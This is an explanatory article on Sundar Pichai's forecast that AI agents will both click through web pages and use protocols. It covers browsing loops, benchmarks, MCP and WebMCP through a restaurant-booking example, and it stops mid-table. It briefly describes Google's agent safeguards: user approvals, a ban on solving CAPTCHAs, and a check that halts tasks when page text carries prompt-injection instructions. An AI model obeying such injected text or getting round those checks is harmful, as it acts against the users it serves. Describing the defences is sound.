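# Pichai's forecast that AI agents will both click through web pages and use protocols

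## What Pichai said and what the words mean

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions towards a goal, observes the results and decides what to do next. For example, an agent can reserve a table at a restaurant, while a chatbot only lists restaurants. The agent can make the reservation in two ways. It can read and click through the restaurant's web pages as a customer would, or it can exchange messages with the restaurant's booking system in a format that both systems support, without opening a page.

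In October 2026 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, said he expects AI agents both to click through web pages and to use protocols, which are shared message formats. He added that protocols scale better but will take longer to develop. Google has a large influence on the outcome because it runs a dominant search engine and browser, operates its own agents and helps write the protocols.

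### The remark and its setting

The forecast appeared in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for people who work on how websites show up in search results. Southern (2026), in *Pichai Says AI Agents Will Click Through Pages And Use Protocols*, reported on 22 October that Pichai expects agents to reach websites both by browsing pages and through protocols. In Southern's summary of Pichai's view, protocols "scale better but will take longer to develop". The wording is Southern's, so an argument that depends on a single word, such as "scale", has to allow for paraphrase.

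Pichai probably made the remark on the Big Technology Podcast, in an interview with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Kantrowitz published the interview on 20 October, two days before Southern's article, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). 龙 writes in *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, an account for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that it was recorded in a studio in Mountain View, California. The interview was Pichai's first long public one after the release of Gemini 4 Argon, Google's flagship model.

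The link between the remark and this interview is an inference from timing and subject. EconoTimes and 龙 both focus on Google's shortage of computing capacity, and neither mentions how agents reach websites. But in *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026), a newsletter account of the interview, Pichai describes personal agents that will run in the background in Google Search, Gmail and the Gemini app, Google's AI assistant. A few hours before Southern's article, the same trade publication ran *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Views Search Absorbed Into Agentic Layer* (Montti, 2026), which covers Pichai's view that an "agentic layer" will unify Search with Google's AI products.

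### The terms, in one restaurant booking

Suppose that someone asks an agent to book a table for four at a neighbourhood restaurant on Friday at half past seven.

The restaurant has a website, and the site owner (the business or person who runs it) decides what agents may do there. A web page is a document that the site sends to a browser, which draws it on the screen. The booking page has a calendar, a menu for the number of guests, boxes for a name and a telephone number, and a button marked "Reserve". The restaurant designed this page for people to read and click. Page browsing is an agent's use of a website through such pages. The agent reads the page, picks Friday in the calendar, sets the menu to four, types the name and clicks the button. The restaurant doesn't have to do anything new for this to work, and its staff may not notice that the customer was software.

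When a customer clicks "Reserve", the page usually sends a short message with the date, time and party size to the program that keeps the restaurant's bookings, which returns whether the table is free or taken. The interface that lets one program request data or actions from another in this way is called an application programming interface (API). An agent that could send the same message itself would not need the page's calendar or button.

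Each site may have its own API. One restaurant's might label the number of guests "guests", another's might label it "party_size", and a third's might require a deposit before holding a table. The agent operator (the company that runs the agent for users, such as Google or OpenAI) would have to write and maintain a separate connection for each. A protocol, which is a published set of rules for messages, removes that work. Any agent and any site that follow the rules can work together, even if their makers have never been in contact. Under a booking protocol, every participating restaurant would use the same formats to list free tables, accept reservations and report failures.

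Pichai contrasts web pages laid out for people with messages that programs send each other to get a task done. He is using "protocols" in a narrow sense, since browsers and sites already exchange pages through a protocol, HTTP, whether a person or an agent is doing the clicking.

### Four claims in one forecast

The forecast bundles four claims, and they differ a good deal in how much they risk.

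The safest part of the forecast is that agents will browse pages, because they already do. In May 2026 Google introduced Gemini Spark, which Fortune (2026) describes as a persistent agent, one that keeps working and retains context over time, whereas a chatbot answers once and waits. Google designed Spark to complete tasks across Google products, including Gmail, Docs and Chrome. Pichai expects browsing to remain one of the ways agents use websites, so a restaurant with only an ordinary booking page would still get reservations from them.

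It is nearly as safe to predict that agents will use protocols. At the same event, Google announced protocols for purchases that agents make on a user's behalf. SEOFOMO's *The Search Updates & News of the Week are Here* (2026), a newsletter for search marketers, reported that by September Google was telling some online merchants that their products qualified automatically for checkout inside its AI products. This half of the forecast would be true if even one agent used each route. The share of bookings and purchases that goes each way is more interesting, but the forecast as Southern summarises it gives no figure for that.

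The claim that protocols scale better could be wrong, and it has more than one meaning. It may be about the computing needed for a single task, because an agent that reads a page has to work out which box is which, and an agent that sends a message in a known format does not. Computing is a pressing matter for Google at the moment. Pichai told Kantrowitz that a new customer who wanted computing capacity for 2027 would find it "incredibly difficult" to get, EconoTimes reported, and Dominguez quotes him on a growing share of requests to the Gemini app that are tasks for an agent, where a year earlier most were chats. Or "scale" may be about reliability, since a small rate of wrong clicks produces many wrong bookings when there are millions of them. If it is about the number of sites an agent can use, however, page browsing has the advantage at the start, because it works, well or badly, on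 any site with a page, while a protocol works only on the sites that have adopted it.

This last point is part of the reason protocols will take longer to develop. "Develop" could mean writing the rules, which a few companies can do in months. It could also include adoption, which requires work from site owners who may have little reason to hurry. A restaurant whose website a relative built years ago will not support a new standard until somebody, most likely its booking software supplier, adds that support. These delays have different causes, so a forecast that combines them is hard to check.

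Together, the two comparisons suggest that page browsing will carry most of the traffic at first and that protocols will gain on it later. Pichai doesn't say whether protocols will then replace page browsing or level off, leaving agents to browse the many small sites that never adopt them. He also gives no date and names no protocol. The lack of a named protocol is important because several are competing for the same work, and "protocols scale better" could be true of one that most sites adopt but false of five that each cover a fifth of sites.

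### What he had said before

Pichai had talked about agents for some time before October, mostly about what Google's own products would become. In an earlier interview with Forward Future, an AI newsletter, he discussed the importance of open protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that servers use to offer tools and data to AI models. He was talking about agent memory and lock-in, where users find it hard to leave an agent that has learned about them.

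Pichai made his best-known statement on Search in April 2026 on Cheeky Pint, a podcast by John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. The investor Elad Gil asked him whether Search would still exist in ten years. Pichai answered that it keeps evolving and that "Search would be an agent manager". He had in mind something like Antigravity, a Google product he uses to run several agents at once. He expected many queries that now only seek information to become tasks, some of them long, and users to have several running without waiting for any of them. A restaurant booking would then be one of many tasks, and the user might never see the restaurant's page.

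Pichai told Gil that ten years was too far to look ahead, since the models would be dramatically different in one year. He also defended having two products, Search and Gemini, which he said would overlap in some ways and "profoundly diverge" in others.

Pichai discussed Google's agents again in an interview with Nilay Patel for The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, recorded on 26 May, a week after Google announced Spark (PPC Land, 2026). They talked about how Spark and Antigravity work, and Pichai conceded, somewhat reluctantly, that at least one current Search experience is more opinionated than it should be. Clearer signs that Google would merge Search, chat and agents came in the autumn. Riley (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* that the Gemini app gained a mode for tasks on 13 October. According to Dominguez, Pichai told Kantrowitz a week later that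 users need not think about whether they want a chat or an agent, because the app will work it out. After Alphabet's third-quarter results, Haynes (2026) wrote in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* that ordinary Search, the AI summaries above its results and its conversational AI Mode were becoming one product.

Google was making similar plans internally. In October Liz Reid, who runs Search, shared a roadmap with some employees for turning Search into a "personal knowledge agent", according to TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026).

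All of these statements concern Google's side of the transaction, where a user asks for a table. The October remark is about the other side, where an agent has to book the table through somebody else's website. If Search is to manage agents, they need access to those websites, and Google has much less control over that access than over its own search box.

### Google's interests

Google has a stake in almost every part of the market Pichai is forecasting. Search, which makes its money from advertising, is Google's biggest source of revenue, TechSpot notes. Google also owns Chrome, which people and a growing number of agents use to open web pages. By May 2026 it had 13 products with more than a billion users each, Fortune reported, so an agent it builds into a few of them has a huge audience from the first day. On Cheeky Pint, Pichai put Google's yearly capital spending at about $180 billion,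 up from $30 billion, and agents that work for hours on a user's errands could help pay for it.

Google has written some of the protocols and can also encourage sites to adopt them. SEOFOMO reported in September that Lighthouse, Google's free tool for developers to test the quality of their pages, now includes a check for Agentic Resource Discovery, a proposed standard for how agents find an organisation's tools and services. The check does not count towards a site's audit for search engines, but site owners have long paid attention to what Google measures. Google therefore has some power to shorten the delay Pichai predicts by adding a standard to their list of things to fix.

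When a person searches for a restaurant, they see a page of results on which restaurants pay to appear. An agent that goes straight to a booking leaves fewer places for advertisements, whether it clicks through pages or uses a protocol. Google already has a milder version of this problem. According to the summary in SEOFOMO's *SEO & AI Search News and Treats of the Week* (2026), Google acknowledged in its third-quarter results that AI Mode earns less than ordinary Search, and that this had held back Search's performance while the number of queries grew. Google is responding by putting more advertising in AI Mode. Publishers, who depend on visits from Search, worry that those visits will stop.

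Google is well placed whichever route agents take, because many of those that click through pages will do so in Chrome, and Google has helped write several of the protocols and runs agents that use them. Pichai therefore risks nothing by forecasting that both will happen, and the forecast commits Google to neither. It is good evidence of what Google means to build, since he can direct the company to build it. It is much weaker evidence of what a restaurant owner will do, or a large retailer that would prefer customers to come to its own site, because he does not control their decisions.

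## How an agent clicks through a web page

An agent browses a web page in a loop. It observes the page and chooses an action, the browser carries it out, and the agent observes the page again to see what changed. The agent repeats this until it judges the task complete or reaches a step limit.

### The loop

Google publishes a guide for developers who build browsing agents on its Gemini models. The model runs on Google's servers, and the developer's program controls the browser. The program first sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. In one example, the function is "click", the arguments are a horizontal position of 450 and a vertical position of 120, and a note gives the purpose: "Click the search box to type the destination." The program clicks there, waits for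 the page to load, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model.

The model can't act on the page directly, so the program can stop an action before it happens. Google's safety system can mark a tool call as blocked or as needing the user's approval, and the developer has to write code that enforces the decision.

Every round takes time, and the page may change between the screenshot and the click. Some agents therefore send several actions at once. In tests for *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 took about 103 rounds per task when it could batch its actions and about 190 when it had to send them one at a time. But an agent that batches its actions doesn't see the page again until the whole batch has run.

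### What the agent observes

An agent can receive a page as a screenshot, as the DOM or as an accessibility tree. The DOM is the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, and developers usually pass it to the model as HTML, the code for web pages. The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the DOM that lists buttons, fields and links with their labels. Browsers produce it for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users.

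*TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia front page in all three forms. In the HTML, a link to the home page is a line of code with an address and several attributes. In the accessibility tree, it is "link 'HomePage', clickable, visible", preceded by a number. In the screenshot, it is a word near the top of the picture.

The forms differ widely in length. Models process text in tokens, which are short fragments of words, and agent operators generally pay by the token. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured the average input per step on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks such as filling in forms and ordering items. The table gives the paper's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

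| Observation | Shows | Misses | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Layout, colours, pictures, anything on the visible screen | Whatever lies further down the page | About 730, on top of the accessibility tree |
| DOM, as HTML | Nearly all of the structure, including parts off the screen | The finished look of the page | 56,653 |
| Accessibility tree | The role and label of each button, field and link | Most of the layout, and elements without proper labels | 6,720 |

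A restaurant's "Reserve" button is often at the bottom of a long form. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll before it can choose the button, while one using the DOM or the accessibility tree may already have it in its list of page elements.

The accessibility tree is short and names the page's controls, but its quality depends on the people who built the site. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), many commercial sites fall short of accessibility guidelines because their developers did not put in the extra work, and agent builders often combine the tree with screenshots to cover the gaps. *Region4Web* (2026) adds that the tree is less informative on pages that show their content on a canvas, a blank area that the site's code draws on. A restaurant's site could cause this problem if it used a canvas to show a floor plan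 for choosing a table. Screenshots don't depend on developers' accessibility work, and *OS-Omni* (2026), another benchmark, uses them in its main tests because they are available on every kind of device.

Giving a model a page's HTML instead of its shorter accessibility tree helps some models and hurts others. Enomoto and colleagues ran 330 WorkArena tasks with a limit of 15 steps each. GPT-5.1 on its higher reasoning setting completed 55.8% of them with the accessibility tree and 73.3% with HTML, while gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. With HTML, stronger models made fewer clicks that landed on an overlapping element, probably because the HTML included layout rules about which element lies on top. The small model more often named elements that did not exist. HTML helped mostly with sorting and filtering lists and reading charts, and it tended to do slightly worse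 on forms. A booking page is mainly a form, so an extra 50,000 tokens per step would probably be wasted on it.

Agents also do better when their input includes earlier observations. Enomoto and colleagues found that including the previous four improved every model they reported, but required roughly four times as much input. Another version covered nine earlier steps by including only what had changed, which took about twice the input of a single page.

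### From "press Reserve" to a click

Google's guide defines 20 browser actions. Most are mouse and keyboard actions, such as clicking, double-clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing key combinations. The rest include opening an address, going back or forward a page, waiting, and taking a new screenshot. Booking a restaurant takes only a few of these actions.

Choosing an action is often easier than specifying where to perform it. Google's models give the position on a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, whatever the screen size, and the developer's program converts it to pixels. Suppose the next action is to press "Reserve" and the model outputs 500 across and 870 down. In a browser window 1,440 pixels wide and 900 high, the program multiplies 1,440 by 0.5 and 900 by 0.87, then clicks at pixel (720, 783).

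An agent with an accessibility tree does not need to work out where a button is on the screen. Each element in the tree has a number, so the model can specify element 42, and the program finds and clicks it. Enomoto and colleagues used this method. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) describes combining the tree with a screenshot whose numbers match those in the tree. The model can then recognize a button by its appearance and give its number.

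Mistakes are easier to detect when the model identifies elements by number. If it gives a number that matches no element, the program returns an error and the agent can try again. A click by position that is a few pixels off may select a table at 7.45 pm when the user wanted 7.30, without causing an error.

### The booking, click by click

In this example, the user makes the request on Monday 30 November 2026, so the Friday is 4 December. The agent works from screenshots and follows the rules on user approval in Google's guide.

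| Step | What is on the screen | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An empty browser window | Open the restaurant's address |
| 2 | Home page, with a cookie banner over the lower half | Hand over to the user, who clicks "Reject all" |
| 3 | Home page without the banner | Click "Book a table" |
| 4 | Booking form with an empty date box | Click the date box |
| 5 | A calendar for November | Click the arrow to the next month |
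| 6 | The calendar for December | Click 4 |
| 7 | The form, with "Fri 4 Dec" in the date box | Click the menu for the number of guests |
| 8 | The open menu | Click 4 |
| 9 | The form, with no times in view | Scroll down |
| 10 | A row of free times | Click 7.30 pm |
| 11 | A login page | Ask the user to log in |
| 12 | Contact details, with the name already there | Click the telephone box |
| 13 | A cursor in the telephone box | Type the number |
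| 14 | The completed form | Ask the user to approve, then click "Reserve" |
| 15 | A spinning wheel | Wait, then read the confirmation |

The cookie banner stops the agent because accepting or rejecting cookies is a decision about the user's privacy. Google's models have a built-in policy of handing control to the user at such banners. If an agent lacks that policy, the banner may still cover the "Book a table" button and catch any click meant for it. Enomoto and colleagues counted clicks caught this way as a separate type of error.

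An agent can choose the wrong date in the date picker. A calendar for November 2026 has a 4 near the top for Wednesday 4 November, which has already passed, and may have a grey 4 in its last row for Friday 4 December, the correct date. An agent that just looks for a 4 could click either one. Typing the date avoids the calendar, but then the agent has to know whether the site reads 04/12 as 4 December or 12 April.

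Google gives developers sample instructions that require the agent to ask before it logs in to any account. The user can type the password, so the agent never needs to have it. The instructions also forbid the agent from solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep software out, even when it can. Under the same instructions, the agent should fill in the whole form first and ask for approval just before the last click, which it can't undo.

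A person therefore has to step in at three of the 15 steps. This is a minor nuisance for someone watching the screen, but it is a poor fit for the personal agents Pichai described to Kantrowitz, which are meant to run in the background. An agent that follows these rules would open the restaurant's home page and wait at the cookie banner for the user to respond. Developers can switch off some of the built-in policies, although Google warns that the model may ask for confirmation anyway.

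### Google's models and their rivals

Google released its first model of this kind for developers, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, in October 2025. In one sample task from Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, the model had to arrange a follow-up appointment with a named specialist on a given day, at any time after 8 am, a task similar to booking a restaurant. The same model ran Google's own browsing products, including Project Mariner, an experimental browsing agent, and the agentic features in AI Mode, according to 9to5Google's *‘Gemini 2.5 Computer Use’ model enters preview with strong web, Android performance*. Google's newer agent, Gemini Spark, also works in Chrome.

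In June 2026 Google moved computer use from a specialised model into its main Flash model, where it covers phones and desktops as well as browsers (Quiros, 2026, *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*). Google added two optional safeguards for businesses. One requires the user's approval for sensitive actions, and the other stops a task when text on the page contains instructions aimed at the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Gemini 3.5 Flash can also call other programs' functions directly, so one agent can work in both of the ways Pichai forecast. It can click through a restaurant's page and use a direct connection where the restaurant offers one.

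Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and offered it to both consumers and developers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A later version of Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, lists Gemini 4 models among those that can operate a browser. The guide describes computer use as a preview that may contain errors and security vulnerabilities, and advises against using it where a serious error could not be corrected. By that standard, an agent could reasonably book a table for four, which the user can usually cancel, but not a non-refundable flight.

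OpenAI is less reserved, and its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model state of the art at both computer use and browsing. OpenAI lists filling in online forms and organising calendars among the tasks the model can handle. It also has a browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with an agent mode. OpenAI updated Codex, the software through which the model operates a computer, when it released GPT-6 Astra, and it reports that the two together finish web tasks 1.9 times as fast as its previous model did. Anthropic's Claude models, the other main rival, hold several of the top benchmark scores.

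### How well agents browse

Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. It has 300 tasks on 136 sites, such as finding full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. Easy tasks take one to five steps, medium ones six to ten, and hard ones eleven or more, so the restaurant booking would count as hard. In October 2025 VentureBeat reported success rates of 65.7% for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, 61.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 44.3% for OpenAI's agent. By August 2026 the highest rate was 97.7%, for an agent from the company Hark, according to *Computer-use leaderboards* by Yutori, which also makes browsing agents.

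Small differences on this benchmark mean little, because the results depend on who judges them. Human judges scored Hark's results. Other teams use a judge they built themselves or WebJudge, an AI model whose verdicts match those of human judges about 85% of the time. Steel.dev, a vendor that tracks benchmark results, lists Yutori's agent at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge. The software around the model also affects the results. On Princeton University's leaderboard, *Online Mind2Web*, the same GPT-5 model completed 42.3% of the tasks in one setup and 32.0% in another. Still, the rise from about 66% to nearly 98% in ten months is far too large for differences in judging alone to explain, and agents can now complete nearly all short tasks on ordinary public websites.

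Other tests of short tasks give similar results. OSWorld-Verified has 369 tasks on a desktop computer, many of them outside the browser. XLANG Lab produced it by correcting an older benchmark after working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. A typical task in the original took a person about two minutes. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks in August 2026 without an accessibility tree, the best result for a single model, and the best system of any kind reached 90.2%.

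Agents score lower on messier tasks. MyPCBench gives an agent 184 tasks on a computer where a fictional user is already logged in to 17 web applications. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0% of them perfectly, the best result that Yutori listed in July. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* describes a test on live sites with long forms, documents to download and pages that change as the agent works. Claude Fable 5 completed 80 of the 100 tasks, 12 more than the next model, and the run cost $580.87, or almost $6 per task.

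*OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators released in June 2026, is much harder. The team considered older benchmarks, including the well-known web-agent test WebArena, mostly too short and narrow. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and two people completed each task independently to confirm that it was possible. The tasks run on a real desktop with 31 websites that the team hosts itself, so no site can change its layout or block the agent during a test. In one task, the agent files an expense claim from receipts, bank records and emails, and a new email can arrive partway through that changes what it should claim.

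Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and the scoring looks at the state in which the agent leaves the computer. The partial score is the share of checkpoints that the agent satisfies. The strict score counts only tasks on which it satisfies all of them, and this is the one that Epoch AI, a research group, puts in its charts. A user who wants a table would also choose the strict score, since a booking with the right date, time and name but the wrong number of guests is still a bad booking. Steel.dev listed these results by late November:

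| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic changed some tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Not listed | Offline subset of the tasks |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not listed | Offline subset, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, which helped make the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark team's own run in June |

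The conditions differ too much to rank the agents exactly, but the strict score has clearly risen a long way since June. Even so, the best agent on the list finished fewer than half of the tasks by that measure. Agents have also become faster. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, down from about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How errors compound

Long tasks are probably so much harder because every step is another chance to fail. Suppose that each of the 15 steps in the booking succeeds 98% of the time and that a single failure ruins it. The chance that all 15 succeed is 0.98^15, or about 74%. Raising the success rate per step to 99.5% increases that chance to about 93%, so a small improvement on each step cuts failed bookings from 26 in 100 to seven. The effect is much stronger on longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task on *OSWorld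 2.0* when it worked one action at a time. With that many steps, even a 99.5% success rate per step would complete only 20% of tasks.

Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks in that setup, which makes the calculation look better than it is. One problem is that it ignores agents' ability to correct their mistakes, which they have because the loop shows them the page again after each action. If the agent clicks 5 December by accident, the next screenshot has "Sat 5 Dec" in the date box, and the agent can open the calendar again. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, a 2% error rate per step leaves only 0.2% uncorrected, and the booking succeeds 97% of the time.

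The agents that the *OSWorld 2.0* team studied in June spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair. They were good at individual clicks but failed because they lost track of the user's conditions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or didn't check the result. Counting misclicks would miss almost all of these failures.

The multiplication also assumes that the steps are independent, which they aren't. If the agent misreads "Friday" as 11 December at the start, it can make every later click correctly and still book the wrong evening. An agent that can operate a restaurant's calendar today can probably operate it tomorrow, while one that can't may fail at every attempt. In the extreme case, where all the steps succeed or fail together, a 98% success rate per step gives a 98% success rate for the whole booking, however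 many steps it has.

The June results suggest this clustering. Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of the checkpoints. If it had a separate 55% chance of passing each one, its chance of passing all 27 in a typical task would be below one in ten million, yet it completed a fifth of the tasks. Some tasks were evidently well within its abilities and others far beyond them. Task length still mattered. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. With similar clustering in restaurant bookings, an agent would book reliably through most sites and fail repeatedly at a few, perhaps those with an unusual calendar or a badly made form.

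Some mistakes also do more harm than others. A click on the wrong month takes another click or two to fix. If a wrong date is still there at step 14, the user doesn't get the table they wanted, or the restaurant holds a table that nobody uses. Google's rule is that the agent should ask the user just before the final click. The user can then catch any error visible on the completed form, however early the agent made it, but only if they read the form before approving it.

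## How an agent uses a protocol instead of a page

The restaurant booking took 15 steps because the agent had to use a page designed for people. With a protocol, the restaurant's booking system describes its functions in a format that programs can read, and the agent sends a request that fits the description.

Whether an agent browses a page or uses a protocol, its model produces a tool call and other software carries it out. For browsing, the model's developer defines general functions, such as "click" and "type", once for all sites. With a protocol, the site owner defines the functions, so a restaurant can offer one that books a table.

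### The stages of an exchange

A protocol of this kind has to cover five stages:

1. The agent finds a system that can take the booking and learns which functions it offers.
2. The agent reads a description of each function, including the inputs. Without one, it wouldn't know whether to send "Friday", "4 December" or "2026-12-04".
3. The agent shows whom it acts for and what that person has allowed. Handing over the user's password would be a poor way to do this, because the agent could then do anything the user can.
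4. The agent sends the call, with the function's name and a value for each input.
5. The agent handles the reply, which has to distinguish a booking from a refusal ("we're full at 7.30") and a refusal from a technical fault. If no reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the restaurant is holding a table, and a second attempt could reserve two.

### A table for four in MCP

According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and an MCP client is the part of an agent's software that sends requests to it. The restaurant's MCP server would probably belong to its booking software supplier. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the server, and the client then passes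 the result back to the model.

The client first needs the server's address, which a user or an agent operator usually enters in the agent's settings. The proposed Agentic Resource Discovery standard is meant to let agents find such servers themselves.

If the restaurant takes bookings from anyone, the agent may not have to log in. If it ties bookings to customer accounts, MCP uses OAuth, the standard behind many "Sign in with Google" buttons. The user's browser opens the supplier's login page, where the user logs in and approves the agent's access. The client receives a short-lived code, exchanges it for an access token and attaches the token to its later requests. The agent never receives the password, and the supplier can limit the token to bookings.

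Model Context Protocol (2026) states that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. The protocol's July 2026 version closes a loophole by requiring the client to check which login service issued a code before exchanging it.

The client next sends a request called `tools/list`. Suppose that the restaurant offers two tools, `find_tables` and `book_table`. A simplified description of the second would look like this:

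```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "title": "Book a table",
  "description": "Reserves a table. Use find_tables first to see free times.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
      "time": { "type": "string", "description": "24-hour clock" },
      "party_size": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 8 },
      "name": { "type": "string" },
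      "phone": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["date", "time", "party_size", "name", "phone"]
  }
}
```

The client uses `name` to call the tool, while `title` is a label for people. The model reads `description` to decide when to use the tool. `inputSchema` describes the inputs in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. Under `properties`, each input has a type and sometimes a limit, so a request for a table for 20 fails before it reaches the reservations book. The `date` format puts the year first, so the site can't confuse the day with the month. A request must include every input listed under `required`.

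The agent calls `find_tables` for Friday and learns that 7.30 pm is free. It then sends the booking:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "book_table",
    "arguments": {
      "date": "2026-12-04",
      "time": "19:30",
      "party_size": 4,
      "name": "Maya Shah",
      "phone": "020 7946 0123"
    },
    "_meta": { "clientInfo": { "name": "example-agent", "version": "1.0" } }
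  }
}
```

The `jsonrpc` field gives the version of JSON-RPC, an older standard for requests between programs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires every message to follow this standard. The server repeats the `id` in its reply so that the client can match the reply to the request. `method` gives the kind of request, and `params` holds the tool's name and arguments. `_meta` identifies the client software, and in a full message it also gives the protocol version and the optional features the client supports. The client repeats the method and the tool's name in the headers of the web request, so the supplier's network equipment can direct or limit the traffic without reading the message itself.

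Suppose also that the restaurant charges £10 a head if nobody turns up, and wants the customer to accept this. Before booking the table, the server returns a result of type `input_required` with the question. The agent asks the user, and the client sends the original call again with the answer in a field named `inputResponses`. The Model Context Protocol specification requires the client to also return any `requestState` value the server sent with the question, so the server can resume the booking. Supabase, a database company, plans to use the same feature to confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it.

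The server can now complete the booking:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Booked for 4 on Fri 4 Dec, 19:30. Ref K7Q2." }
    ]
  }
}
```

If somebody else had since taken the table, the server would return a result marked `isError`, with a message such as "19:30 is full, 20:15 is free". The model can read this and offer the later time. Calling a tool that doesn't exist produces a JSON-RPC error with a numeric code, which usually points to a software fault. If a reply is lost and the agent tries again, MCP doesn't by itself prevent a double booking. To prevent one, the restaurant's tool could accept a unique code with each booking and return the existing reservation when the same code arrives twice.

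After the login, the agent makes four requests: one for the list of tools, one for available tables, and two for the booking. It encounters no cookie banner or calendar. The user still has to log in and accept the fee, so a personal agent running in the background would have to stop and wait for its user here too.

### What MCP standardises, and who controls it

MCP fixes the form of the messages but lets each site define its own tools. One restaurant may call its tool `book_table` while another calls it `reserve`, and the inputs may differ, as they do between sites' own APIs. A standard this loose can work for agents because a language model can read each tool's description and fill in the right fields. But the site owner writes that description, and if it is vague, the model can still make a wrong call. A stricter protocol would set the same fields for every site in a trade, as the payment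 standards do for purchases.

MCP's maintainers name each version after its release date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. In earlier versions, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release notes, a client had to identify itself first, and the server issued a session number that tied the client to one machine. Each request now carries everything the server needs, so any of a supplier's machines can answer it. If a tool has to keep information between calls, it returns a code for the model to pass back. For example, `find_tables` could hold the 7.30 table for five minutes and return a hold number for the agent to include in its booking.

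In December 2025 Anthropic gave the MCP standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The Model Context Protocol (2025) release had formalised the project's governance structure and working groups a month earlier. Anyone can bring an idea to a working group, and Core Maintainers help decide which proposals enter the next version. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog announced a fixed schedule of two versions a year, in March and September, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Proposals that aren't ready will wait for a later version. The maintainers promise to keep features for at least twelve months after marking them for removal, so a booking supplier has some warning before its server stops working with new agents.

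### WebMCP: tools inside the page

WebMCP is a proposed browser standard by which a web page offers tools to an agent visiting it. The restaurant doesn't have to run an MCP server. It adds code such as the following to its booking page:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "book_table",
  description: "Reserves a table at this restaurant.",
  inputSchema: bookingSchema,
  annotations: { consequentialHint: true },
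  execute: async (input) => makeBooking(input)
});
```

The name, description and input schema serve the same purpose as in MCP. `execute` contains the function that the browser runs when an agent calls the tool, which can be the function that the "Reserve" button already uses. `consequentialHint` marks an action with real consequences, such as a booking. Klepper and Beaufort (2026) explain in *Imperative API* that a browser can use this hint to require the user's confirmation before the tool runs.

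The user's agent opens the booking page, and the page registers its tools with the browser. The browser gives the agent a list of these tools, the agent calls `book_table`, and the browser runs the restaurant's function inside the page. If the user is logged in to the site, the function runs with that login, so the agent doesn't need its own token.

A site owner can also turn an ordinary form into a tool by adding attributes to its HTML. `toolname` and `tooldescription` go on the form, and `toolparamdescription` explains each field. The browser then builds the input schema from the form, according to *What Is WebMCP?*, a page in a community directory. Google demonstrates this method with a reservation form for a fictional restaurant, Le Petit Bistro. Another demonstration, Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, shows two copies of a booking widget side by side. An agent searches more than 40 DOM elements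 for the right controls on one copy, but chooses from three tools on the other.

An agent that takes a new screenshot at every step can usually find a button that a site has moved, though a script that looks for the button at a fixed place in the DOM will break. Bloggers who favour WebMCP sometimes exaggerate how fragile browsing is. In *WebMCP*, which uses a restaurant's `book_table` tool as its example, Menon (2026) writes that an agent breaks if the site moves a button.

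WebMCP falls between the two routes in Pichai's forecast, as a comparison of the stages makes clear:

| Stage | Page browsing | WebMCP | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
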